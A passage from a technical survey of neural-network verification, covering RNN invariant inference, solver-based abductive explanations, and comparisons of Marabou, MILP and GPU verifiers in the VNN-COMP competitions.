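The weighted sum is at most 1 + (t − 1) = t. If it is negative, the ReLU returns 0, which is below t. The query is therefore unsat, so h never exceeds 100 in the first 100 steps. The solver treats t as a variable, so a single ReLU covers all the steps.

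*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) automated this method in a tool called RnnVerify, which uses Marabou as its solver. The tool assumes that each memory value stays between two multiples of the number of steps so far. For a single memory unit, it finds the multiple by binary search, raising the bound if a step can break it and lowering the bound if it holds but doesn't prove the property.

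When a layer has several memory units, each bound depends on the others, and correcting one can invalidate another, so RnnVerify uses a MILP solver to choose all the multiples together. Marabou then checks the result. A final query replaces the memory units with inputs that can take any value within their bounds, and checks whether the network's output can violate the property.

Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, a tool based on unrolling, on a small speaker-recognition network. For a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. RnnVerify was thus more than 34,000 times faster, though this comparison covers only one query and the tools were built separately. On shorter sequences both tools proved every query, and RnnVerify's running time depended far less on the number of steps.

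RnnVerify was then tested on six larger networks, with about 220 neurons each, over sequences of 2 to 20 steps. For each query, it tried to prove that small changes to a recording couldn't make the second most likely speaker overtake the most likely one. A proof doesn't rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The slowest took about an hour and a half. Checking invariants took 85% of the total time.

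The other 931 queries remained open. A sat answer to the last query doesn't prove a real violation, because it may use memory values that no sequence of inputs produces. The network may be at fault, or the invariant may be too weak.

RnnVerify proved fewer queries on longer sequences because it considers only bounds that grow in proportion to time. If the example is changed to ht = ReLU(xt + 0.5ht−1), with inputs still at most 1, then h never reaches 2. But h can be 1 after the first step, so the tightest bound proportional to t is h ≤ t. After 100 steps this bound allows values up to 100, so RnnVerify can't prove that h never exceeds 3. The constant bound h ≤ 2 would prove it, since h ≤ 2 at one step implies h ≤ 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2 at the next.

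## How can a solver prove which inputs a decision rests on?

Verifiers can also explain a single decision, such as why a network labels an image as a 7. An abductive explanation is a set S of input features (here, pixels) whose values alone guarantee the decision. This means that every input in a stated domain that agrees with the original input x on S must receive the same class as x.

To check a candidate S, the user fixes the features in S at their values in x, lets the others take any value in the domain, and has the solver search for an input with a different class. If the result is unsat, S is an explanation. If it is sat, the solver returns an input that agrees with x on S but has a different class, so S is not sufficient. The set of all features passes this test but is uninformative, so the aim is to find a small set that passes.

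### Freeing one feature at a time

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use a deletion algorithm:

- Start with every feature fixed.
- Free one feature and ask the solver whether the class can now change.
- If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If it can't, leave the feature free.
- Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

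This takes one query per feature. A single pass is enough because freeing more features later only adds permitted inputs, so any input that changed the class before is still permitted. If a query times out, the algorithm must keep the feature. The result is still an explanation, but it may include unnecessary features.

For example, suppose a network takes three inputs between 0 and 1, computes the score ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + 2·ReLU(x3) − 1.5, and chooses the positive class when the score is above 0. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 2.5. The table shows the lowest score the solver can reach in each test, for two test orders.

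| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | x3 free: 0.5, so x3 stays free | x3 and x1 free: −0.5, so keep x1 | x3 and x2 free: −0.5, so keep x2 | {x1, x2} |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 free: 1.5, so x1 stays free | x1 and x2 free: 0.5, so x2 stays free | all free: −1.5, so keep x3 | {x3} |

Both explanations are subset-minimal, meaning that neither works if any feature is removed. Only {x3} is also the smallest possible.

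Finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many queries. In Ignatiev and colleagues' method, each sat answer shows a group of features that the solver altered to change the class, and every explanation must include at least one of them. The method therefore proposes a smallest set that contains a feature from each group found so far, and stops when the solver answers unsat. In the example, it first proposes the empty set, and the solver returns (0, 0, 0). It might then propose {x1}, for which the solver returns (1, 0, 0), so every explanation must include x2 or x3. If it next proposes {x3}, the solver answers unsat, so {x3} is a smallest explanation.

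The example has a simpler solution because each feature affects the score independently of the others. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers networks with this structure. Freeing x1, x2 and x3 can lower the score by at most 1, 1 and 2 respectively, and the total must stay below 2.5. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first leaves only x3 fixed. In an ordinary network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so sorting features by effect is only a heuristic.

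### Small tables and large images

Ignatiev and colleagues tested subset-minimal and smallest explanations on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Computing a subset-minimal explanation with CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, took less than a second on average. The method also found the smallest explanations for every sample in nine of the datasets. On those nine, the smallest explanations were only slightly smaller than the subset-minimal ones, containing 53% of the features on average compared with 58%.

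Images were much harder. For networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, CPLEX took 53 seconds on average to find a subset-minimal explanation. The general SMT solvers found none within an hour, and no solver found a smallest one. The explanations contained about 500 of the 784 pixels on average (64%), too many for a person to learn much from.

The order of the tests also affected which pixels remained. Testing from the top left to the bottom right freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, giving an explanation that is logically correct but doesn't help a reader understand the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues got more natural explanations by starting with pixels far from the centre, or with the dark pixels. Even then, no explanation for the digit 1 followed its shape exactly. Adding light pixels to a 1 can often turn it into a 3, so some of the dark background has to stay fixed.

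### How far from the smallest?

In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) estimate how much larger an explanation is than the smallest one without finding the smallest. They use Marabou to run the deletion algorithm and, in parallel, to look for single features and pairs of features that can change the class on their own. Every explanation must include each single feature and at least one feature from each pair. These queries are usually quick because nearly all the inputs are fixed.

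In the example, no single feature can change the class, but x1 and x3 together can, and so can x2 and x3. Fixing x3 covers both pairs, so the lower bound on an explanation's size is one feature. {x1, x2} is therefore at most twice as large as the smallest explanation.

Bassan and Katz tested the method on a digit classifier and a clothing classifier, each with 40 hidden neurons. From each dataset, they used the 100 images on which the network was least confident. After an hour, the explanations were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. The method settled 40.4% more pixels on the digit images than their own Marabou version of the older deletion method, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller.

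They also grouped neighbouring pixels into bundles, which the solver frees or fixes together. A few patches are easier to read than scattered pixels, and every bundle run finished within the hour. But a single necessary pixel keeps its whole bundle in the explanation, so bundle explanations contain more pixels in total.

### The choice of domain

Both studies let free features take any value in their full range. When most of an image's pixels are free, the possible images include random noise, which no camera would produce. The network's behaviour on noise can force many pixels into the explanation, even if they make no difference on real images.

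One remedy is to let each free feature move only a limited distance ε from its original value. La Malfa and colleagues did this in 2021 for text classifiers. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe how researchers then applied it to images. The three-input example shows how strongly the result depends on ε:

- With ε = 0.5, the lowest possible score is 0.5 even when all three features are free, so the empty set is an explanation.
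- With ε = 0.7, the empty set fails, but fixing any one feature is enough.
- With the full range from 0 to 1, x3 is the only feature that is enough by itself.

An empty explanation means that the network is locally robust at that distance, not that the decision depends on nothing. Explanations depend on the domain used, so the sizes of two explanations are comparable only if they use the same domain.

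A user can also exclude impossible inputs by adding constraints to the query. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors that always agree. With the constraint x1 = x2, fixing x1 also fixes x2, and the score can't fall below 0.5. The set {x1} is then an explanation, although it isn't one over the full domain. If no one knows how to describe the possible inputs, it is safer to use a domain that is too large, because an explanation that holds for every input in it also holds for the realistic ones, though it may include more features than the realistic inputs require.

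### Fewer and easier queries

An image with 784 pixels needs 784 queries, and they get harder as more pixels become free. *VeriX* (2022) applies the deletion algorithm within a neighbourhood of the image, with Marabou as its solver. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces its successor, VeriX+, and reports smaller explanations in less time.

VeriX+ tests features in groups. If freeing 100 features together can't change the class, one query replaces 100. If it can, VeriX+ halves the group and tries again. It also tests features in a better order, starting with those that can lower the chosen class's score the least when changed alone. De Palma and colleagues compared the two orders on networks with 20 ReLUs. For digits, explanations averaged 91 features with the VeriX order and 72 with the VeriX+ order. For traffic signs, the averages were 737 and 357.

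De Palma and colleagues' method, FaVeX, speeds up the sat queries. These are common because each feature in a minimal explanation needs a counterexample showing that the class can change when that feature is freed. FaVeX starts from the closest thing to a counterexample that it found in the previous query and changes only the newly freed feature. In the first order of the example, testing x1 gives the counterexample (0, 1, 0). To test x2, FaVeX can fix x1 at 1 again, leave x3 at 0 and lower x2, which gives (1, 0, 0). Bassan and Katz had used a similar shortcut earlier.

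FaVeX also stops testing groups once it reaches a single feature that it can't free. If the features are well ordered, most of those after that one belong in the explanation, so testing them in groups would waste queries.

The table shows average times in seconds over 100 images. The first two methods follow the search strategies of VeriX and VeriX+.

| Images | ReLUs | Features kept | One at a time | Groups | FaVeX |
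|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| Digits | 100 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| Colour images | 100 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

The search for counterexamples accounts for most of the gain. On the smaller traffic-sign network, adding this search to group testing cut the average time from 345 to 56 seconds, and switching to single features then cut it to 26 seconds.

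In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) make each query easier by merging neurons, so that a set of inputs sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. This reduced the total time by 41% for digits, 36% for colour images and 56% for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the average explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 without merging. A user can stop at any point and still have a sufficient set.

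### Has Marabou been replaced?

GPU-based verifiers now handle the largest networks in this field. FaVeX uses OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs α,β-CROWN's bound propagation on a GPU, and De Palma and colleagues applied it to a network with 230,000 ReLUs. But on some of their small networks, they found it faster to call the MILP solver Gurobi before any splitting. Bassan and colleagues used CORA, the toolbox that also appears in the proposal for proofs about abstract networks.

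As recently as 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues used Marabou to find minimal feature sets, reusing learned conflicts between queries. De Palma and colleagues ran the VeriX and VeriX+ strategies on OVAL as well, so their speed-ups are little evidence of how Marabou compares with GPU tools.

### When most queries time out

De Palma and colleagues first ran the ordinary method on the network with 230,000 ReLUs, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. For three images of digits, it took four hours per image on average and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It kept each of these pixels because a query timed out, and it never found a counterexample. The method therefore proved that the 452 pixels are sufficient, but not that any of them is needed.

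De Palma and colleagues therefore changed how FaVeX treats a pixel whose query times out. FaVeX still includes the pixel in the explanation but leaves it free in later queries. This permits more inputs, so counterexamples are easier to find. On the same images, the explanations grew slightly to 457 pixels, but FaVeX found counterexamples for 207 of them and took 74 minutes per image. De Palma and colleagues treat the pixels with counterexamples as the most important. In one of their images, these pixels form a recognisable change from one digit to another.

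But these counterexamples don't prove that the pixels are needed, because a counterexample may also change pixels whose queries timed out, which the explanation holds fixed. In De Palma and colleagues' example with nine features, the ordinary method proves that feature 8 can be freed. The new method leaves feature 7 free after a time-out, finds a counterexample when it frees feature 8 as well, and keeps both features in the explanation. This appears to break their definition, which doesn't allow an explanation to include a feature that the verifier can prove unnecessary.

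Explanations remain slow to compute and hard to read for large networks. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters, even those trained to be easy to verify.

### Compared with explanations from sampling

Most explanation tools don't use a verifier. Anchors and SIS, for example, run the network on sampled inputs to find features that seem sufficient. Bassan and colleagues checked these tools' explanations on 100 images per dataset. The table shows how many were provably sufficient and the average time per image.

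| Method | Digits | Colour images | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Verified, with merging | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Anchors is far faster than verification, but SIS took longer than verification on the digits and still usually failed. A single counterexample is enough for a set to fail the test, even if the set works for nearly all inputs. The low percentages show that a user who needs a guarantee can't rely on sampling, but they don't show that Anchors and SIS usually pick irrelevant features, since both methods look for features that are nearly sufficient.

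The two approaches also work well together. Bassan and Katz report that LIME, a popular tool that estimates each feature's importance, very often gives incorrect explanations, but they still use its estimates to decide which features to free first. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a solver can check any other tool's explanation with one query. If the features in the explanation are sufficient, the deletion algorithm only has to test those features.

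A proof that certain inputs are sufficient for a decision applies only to one network. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the voting records of members of the US Congress and explained why each one classified the same person as a Republican. The explanations used three to five of the 16 votes and differed between networks. They describe how each network decides, which may not match how votes and party membership are related in reality.

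### Explaining a series of decisions

A user may want to explain several of an agent's actions in a row. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) defines such an explanation as one set of features for each step. If every state matches the original run on that step's features, the agent must take the same actions.

Suppose a robot's inputs are its battery level and its distance from a wall. It moves forward 1 metre whenever it is more than 2 metres away, and otherwise stops. It starts 4 metres away and moves forward twice. Explaining each action separately requires fixing the distance both times. A joint explanation needs to fix only the first distance, because if that is 4 metres, the second must be 3.

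The solver can check this with the same kind of query used in bounded model checking. The equations for the robot's movement also exclude impossible runs, such as one where the robot jumps from 4 metres to 1 metre in a single step.

Explaining several steps together is harder because both the number of features and the size of the network grow with the number of steps. For the sending-rate agent Aurora, which has 30 inputs, using the deletion algorithm to explain eight decisions together could take 240 queries, each on eight linked copies of the network.

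## How do simplex-based solvers compare with MILP and GPU verifiers?

In the 2017 comparison, Reluplex solved all eight queries and Gurobi solved only three. Within two years, three research groups had published methods faster than Reluplex, none of which repaired ReLUs one at a time as Reluplex did.

### The early reversals

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced ReluVal, which needs no linear programming. It bounds the outputs by symbolic propagation, and if the bounds don't settle the query, it halves an input range and tries again. They reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu properties.

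Solving times have kept falling. On the ACAS Xu property that limits the clear-of-conflict score, Reluplex took days in total, while ReluVal's successor Neurify took minutes. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 ACAS Xu queries listed by Ladner and colleagues, which appear to be the queries for this property. Faster hardware explains only a small part of the speedup.

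*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. It improved both the bounds and the choice of splits, and reported a speed-up of two orders of magnitude over earlier methods.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) returned to MILP in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. They reported running times 100 to 1,000 times faster than the previous state of the art, and verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Their work also explains why Gurobi did so badly in 2017, when Katz and colleagues gave it a very large constant M instead of each ReLU's real bounds.

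If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows an output of at most 0.5 when the input is 0. Replacing the bounds with −M and M, where M = 1,000, raises this maximum to (0 + 1,000)/2 = 500.

Tjeng and colleagues first computed bounds on each neuron's input, using interval arithmetic where it was enough and solving linear programs only for neurons whose phase was still undecided. Every ReLU whose phase the bounds fixed needed no binary variable. In the 2022 experiments that introduced DeepSoI, a MILP encoding solved more than twice as many queries as Reluplex.

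### Why GPU verifiers are faster

A case split produces two subproblems that have the same weights and differ only in some bounds, so bound propagation can process many subproblems at once. To trace a bound on an ACAS Xu output back through one hidden layer, CROWN multiplies a row of 50 coefficients by a 50 × 50 weight matrix. For 4,000 subproblems, a program can stack the rows and compute one matrix product with ten million multiplications, which is the kind of work GPUs are designed for. Each subproblem has its own ReLU relaxations, but these only rescale the coefficients in its row, so the program can still process all the rows together.

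Simplex is much harder to run this way. Each pivot depends on the previous one, and two subproblems soon need different pivots and different numbers of them. Marabou can solve one subproblem per processor core, so at most 64 at once on the largest machine in VNN-COMP.

Bound propagation can give looser bounds than a linear program. α,β-CROWN reduces this gap in two ways. The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines that replace unfixed ReLUs. The verifier adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that tightens the bound.

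The β part accounts for the splits. Take the network ReLU(x) − 2x with x between −1 and 1. In the branch where the ReLU is active, x is at least 0 and the output is −x. A pass that uses this formula but ignores the constraint x ≥ 0 gives an upper bound of 1, at x = −1. For any β ≥ 0, adding βx never lowers the output in this branch, so the maximum of −x + βx over the original range is still a valid upper bound. At β = 1 it is 0, the true maximum. In this example the verifier could narrow the range of x instead, but the β term also works for a neuron deep inside a network, where a split doesn't directly limit any one input.

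With the best values of α and β, the bounds are as tight as those from a linear program over the same triangles. In practice the verifier stops after a limited number of gradient steps, so many of its bounds are somewhat looser. It compensates by processing far more subproblems. Suppose a solver needs to process 1,000 subproblems at 0.2 seconds each, which takes 200 seconds. A GPU verifier that needs 20 times as many subproblems but processes 4,000 every half second finishes in 2.5 seconds.

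(These numbers are invented, and they flatter the GPU a little. A search starts with one subproblem, so the first batches are nearly empty. Large networks also fill the GPU's memory, which forces the verifier to use smaller batches.)

GPU verifiers have also kept tightening their bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers added a method in 2025 that removes parts of a subproblem already known to contain no violation. The developers say the method cut problem size and running time by more than half when they verified Lyapunov functions, the certificates for agents described earlier.

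### Where linear programming still helps

The fastest verifiers still use LP and MILP solvers. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the GPU and then encodes the query as a MILP. It needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, as do Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, which came second and fourth in 2026. Bright, a newer GPU verifier from the University of Kent, can pass individual subproblems to a MILP solver during the search.

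Using a MILP solver makes sense when few ReLUs remain unfixed, because it can then search the remaining combinations itself and has general methods for tightening constraints across several ReLUs at once. The main change since Reluplex is that LP and MILP solvers now usually run after bound propagation has fixed most of the ReLUs.

### What a VNN-COMP score measures

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same queries, so its results are better evidence than most comparisons that developers publish about their own tools. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets 0 for a time-out. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results. Since 2024, tools have earned no extra points for speed.

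Every benchmark therefore has equal weight, however many queries it contains. In 2026, one more correct answer added 8.3 points on the 12 control-system queries but 0.09 points on the 1,080 text-classifier queries.

Each team picks one of several cloud machines that cost about the same to rent, so the scores compare what the tools can do for about the same money. One machine has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and another has 32 cores and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Time limits are short, at 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu query and 20 seconds for a text classifier, whereas Marabou's developers often allow an hour or more.

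Participants also propose the benchmarks, vote on which ones enter the regular track, and can tune their tools to them. For example, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and left out images that plain CROWN could verify. This made the queries harder, but it also removed the ones that Marabou's default bound analysis could have proved without a search.

### Marabou in the competition

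Wu and colleagues report in the Marabou 2.0 paper that Marabou came second in VNN-COMP 2023 and was the best of the tools that ran without a GPU. In 2024 it came third in the official ranking, with 751 points out of a possible 1,200. The table shows how many sat and unsat answers each tool got right, from Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Marabou and PyRAT ran on the 64-core machine without a GPU.

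| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou, sat / unsat | PyRAT, sat / unsat | α,β-CROWN, sat / unsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 45 / 134 | 47 / 137 | 47 / 139 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 21 | 13 / 0 | 13 / 8 | 13 / 8 |
| Colour images (CIFAR100) | 200 | 30 / 0 | 25 / 67 | 32 / 117 |
| Colour images (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 43 / 0 | 31 / 48 | 43 / 131 |
| Aircraft maintenance (Collins) | 62 | 32 / 30 | 28 / 30 | 32 / 30 |
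| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 180 | 134 / 22 | 128 / 22 | 134 / 24 |
| Distribution shifts | 72 | 7 / 62 | 8 / 63 | 8 / 63 |
| Controllers (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 1 / 59 | 1 / 59 | 1 / 59 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 100 | 7 / 46 | 6 / 91 | 7 / 91 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 194 | 0 / 24 | 0 / 53 | 0 / 194 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 375 / 300 | 586 / 277 | 659 / 421 |
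| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 17 / 13 | 17 / 15 | 17 / 15 |
| Total | 2,387 | 704 / 690 | 890 / 870 | 993 / 1,292 |

Excluding safeNLP, where Marabou had many penalties, Marabou found 329 violations and α,β-CROWN found 334. But Marabou proved only 390 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 871. Almost the whole gap is in unsat answers on larger networks. Marabou proved no properties on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

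The lack of a GPU can't fully explain this, because PyRAT proved 115 of the same properties on the same type of machine. PyRAT relies mainly on bound propagation, using sets called zonotopes that track how neurons depend on each other. Its advantage suggests that Marabou's approach itself was slower on these benchmarks.

Marabou did almost as well as the winner on smaller networks. It solved every query about aircraft maintenance and controllers, and 69 of the 72 about distribution shifts. Marabou's own team proposed the distribution-shift benchmark, in which a generative model produces distorted digits and a classifier must still recognise them.

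NeuralSAT finished at the bottom of the 2024 ranking, in eighth place with 0 points, because it returned its counterexamples in a slightly wrong format. The scoring program treated 281 sat answers as errors, and since one error cancels 15 correct answers, the penalties cancelled its points for 489 correct proofs. Brix and colleagues later published corrected results in which NeuralSAT came second and Marabou fourth.

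The format can't be the only thing that changed, though. The original results list NeuralSAT on eight regular benchmarks, which could give it at most 800 points, but its corrected score is 1,113.1. The heading of the corrected results refers to "tool updates", so those results probably include answers from a newer version of the tool.

| Ranking | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
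| 2024, official | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024, corrected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | not ranked |
| 2026 | 1 | 4 | 3 | not ranked |

Marabou was absent from the competition in 2025 and 2026, so there are no recent competition results on any benchmark that compare it with other verifiers.

### The 2026 results

The next table shows the four best tools in the 2026 regular track and the three that ran without a GPU. The track had 3,373 queries and a maximum score of 2,400.

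| Tool | GPU machine | Score | Sat | Unsat | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | yes | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | yes | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | no | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| nnenum | no | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | no | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |

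The top eight tools all used the GPU machine. PyRAT had switched to it from the CPU-only machine. Vibecheck was a new tool built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines bound propagation, MILP solving and branch and bound on the GPU, and finished only 56 queries behind the winner.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries a gradient attack and then one round of bound propagation, with no case splits. It still solved 46% of the queries. It solved 149 of 150 on a malware-classification benchmark, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well a tool searches.

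GPU verifiers also fail to solve the hardest queries. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries in a new benchmark of image classifiers trained to be robust. When the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 timed out. On a benchmark of binarised traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any property.

The closest recent evidence on Marabou comes from *PICID*, whose experiments used two benchmarks that were also in the 2026 competition. Even on 16 cores, Picid left 178 of 1,080 text-classifier queries and 26 of 180 ACAS Xu queries unsolved. The proof-producing version of Marabou, running on one core, left more unsolved. In the competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every query on both benchmarks with time limits of under two minutes, compared with 30 to 90 minutes in the *PICID* experiments.

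The comparison is rough because the machines differ and Marabou and Picid were recording proofs. But proof production alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Do the tools complement each other?

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran several CPU-based and GPU-based verifiers on robustness queries for 79 networks, without tuning the tools to each benchmark as competition entrants do. No verifier was best on every query, so running a combination of them could save time. They measured each tool's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages how much a tool adds to every possible combination of the others.

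The competition results give less reason to combine tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN had the top score, sometimes tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. In 2024, Marabou did not solve more queries than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark, although these totals do not rule out individual queries that only Marabou solved.

Both findings can be right, because expert tuning makes one tool strong across many benchmarks, while a user who relies on default settings may see more variation. The study by König and colleagues predates the current versions, so it can't show whether Marabou would add anything to α,β-CROWN today.

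### Wrong answers

In 2024 Marabou had 403 penalties, more than any other tool, and 402 of them were on the text classifiers. Brix and colleagues count both wrong answers and missing counterexamples as penalties, so some of Marabou's could be due to formatting problems like NeuralSAT's.

However, if α,β-CROWN's answers are right, at least 118 of Marabou's 402 penalties were for returning sat when no violation existed. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 of these queries without a penalty, 659 with sat and 421 with unsat. Marabou was right on 375 of the sat queries and 300 of the unsat ones, which leaves 284 sat and 121 unsat. Even if Marabou had a penalty on all 284 remaining sat queries, the other 118 penalties must be on unsat queries.

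Such errors are easy to catch by running the network, and they didn't affect Marabou's ranking. Without any penalties, its score would have risen from 751 to about 822, well below PyRAT's 1,001. In 2026, by contrast, NeuralSAT's 94 penalties reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT.

A more serious fault affected vision transformers, image classifiers that contain softmax functions and products of variables. The developers of α,β-CROWN found that the competition version of Marabou could return unsat for queries that have counterexamples. Marabou had computed bounds and passed an encoding of the query to Gurobi, which reported that the encoding had no solution. A correct relaxation keeps every real counterexample, so either the encoding or Gurobi's numerical result must have been wrong. Marabou's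 team was still looking for the cause when the report appeared.

Rounding errors can cause the same kind of mistake, and an attacker can exploit them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found violating inputs for networks that a complete verifier had declared robust. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with hidden behaviour that a MILP-based verifier missed. A verifier and the running network may add the same numbers in different orders and get different results. In double precision, for example, 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

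GPU verifiers are also vulnerable to rounding errors. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding errors, but they claim this only for its CPU mode.

### How the competition catches errors

VNN-COMP doesn't check proofs of unsat. It penalises an unsat answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so an incorrect one can still earn full points. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and then searches for extreme outputs, which can't prove that a property holds. Its developer describes its unsat answers as unsound, but it received points for 204 of them in 2026, including 115 on ACAS Xu.

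Results on the vision-transformer benchmark are especially hard to judge. In 2026, ACT returned unsat for all 200 queries and received the top score, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most queries for which an attack could find a violation, and they warned that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its 200 answers may be correct, but the competition result is weak evidence that they are.

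Two benchmarks deal with this problem directly. SAT ReLU turns logic formulas with known answers into networks, so the organisers know in advance whether each query is sat. SoundnessBench contains violations that ordinary attacks struggle to find. In 2026, NeuralSAT had eight penalties on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN had its only penalty there. Vibecheck solved 53 queries to α,β-CROWN's 59 but scored higher because it had no penalty.

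The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of a query's constraints to allow for rounding, but this could make a correct answer count as wrong. For example, the network that computes |x| for x between −1 and 1 cannot output 1.00005, so a query asking whether its output can reach that value is unsat. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, x = 1 would count as a counterexample, and a tool that answered unsat could receive a penalty.

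Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet its constraints exactly, so x = 1.00005 would fail. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, as at x = 1, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't be used against tools that answered unsat. In this example, sat and unsat would both earn 10 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise and name proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal.

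### Choosing a tool for a query

An attack is worth running first if a query is likely to be satisfiable. In 2026, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, without a GPU or case splits.

The evidence favours GPU-based branch and bound for robustness proofs on large image classifiers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A GPU matters less for small networks. In 2024, nnenum solved 185 of 186 ACAS Xu queries using only CPUs. It took 1.3 to 2.4 seconds on each of the first 29, compared with 8.9 to 10.2 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 8.1 to 46.2 seconds for Marabou.

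Queries about several networks used to be a reason to choose Marabou, but VNN-LIB 2.0 has changed that. In a 2026 benchmark that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32.

Marabou remains a reasonable choice for small networks when the user needs constraints that can't be written in a standard file. Marabou and Picid can also supply proofs of unsat answers for a separate program to check, though the competition has never required such proofs. Choosing them for this purpose means longer running times and more unsolved queries. Running the checker is still necessary because Picid has given a wrong unsat answer.
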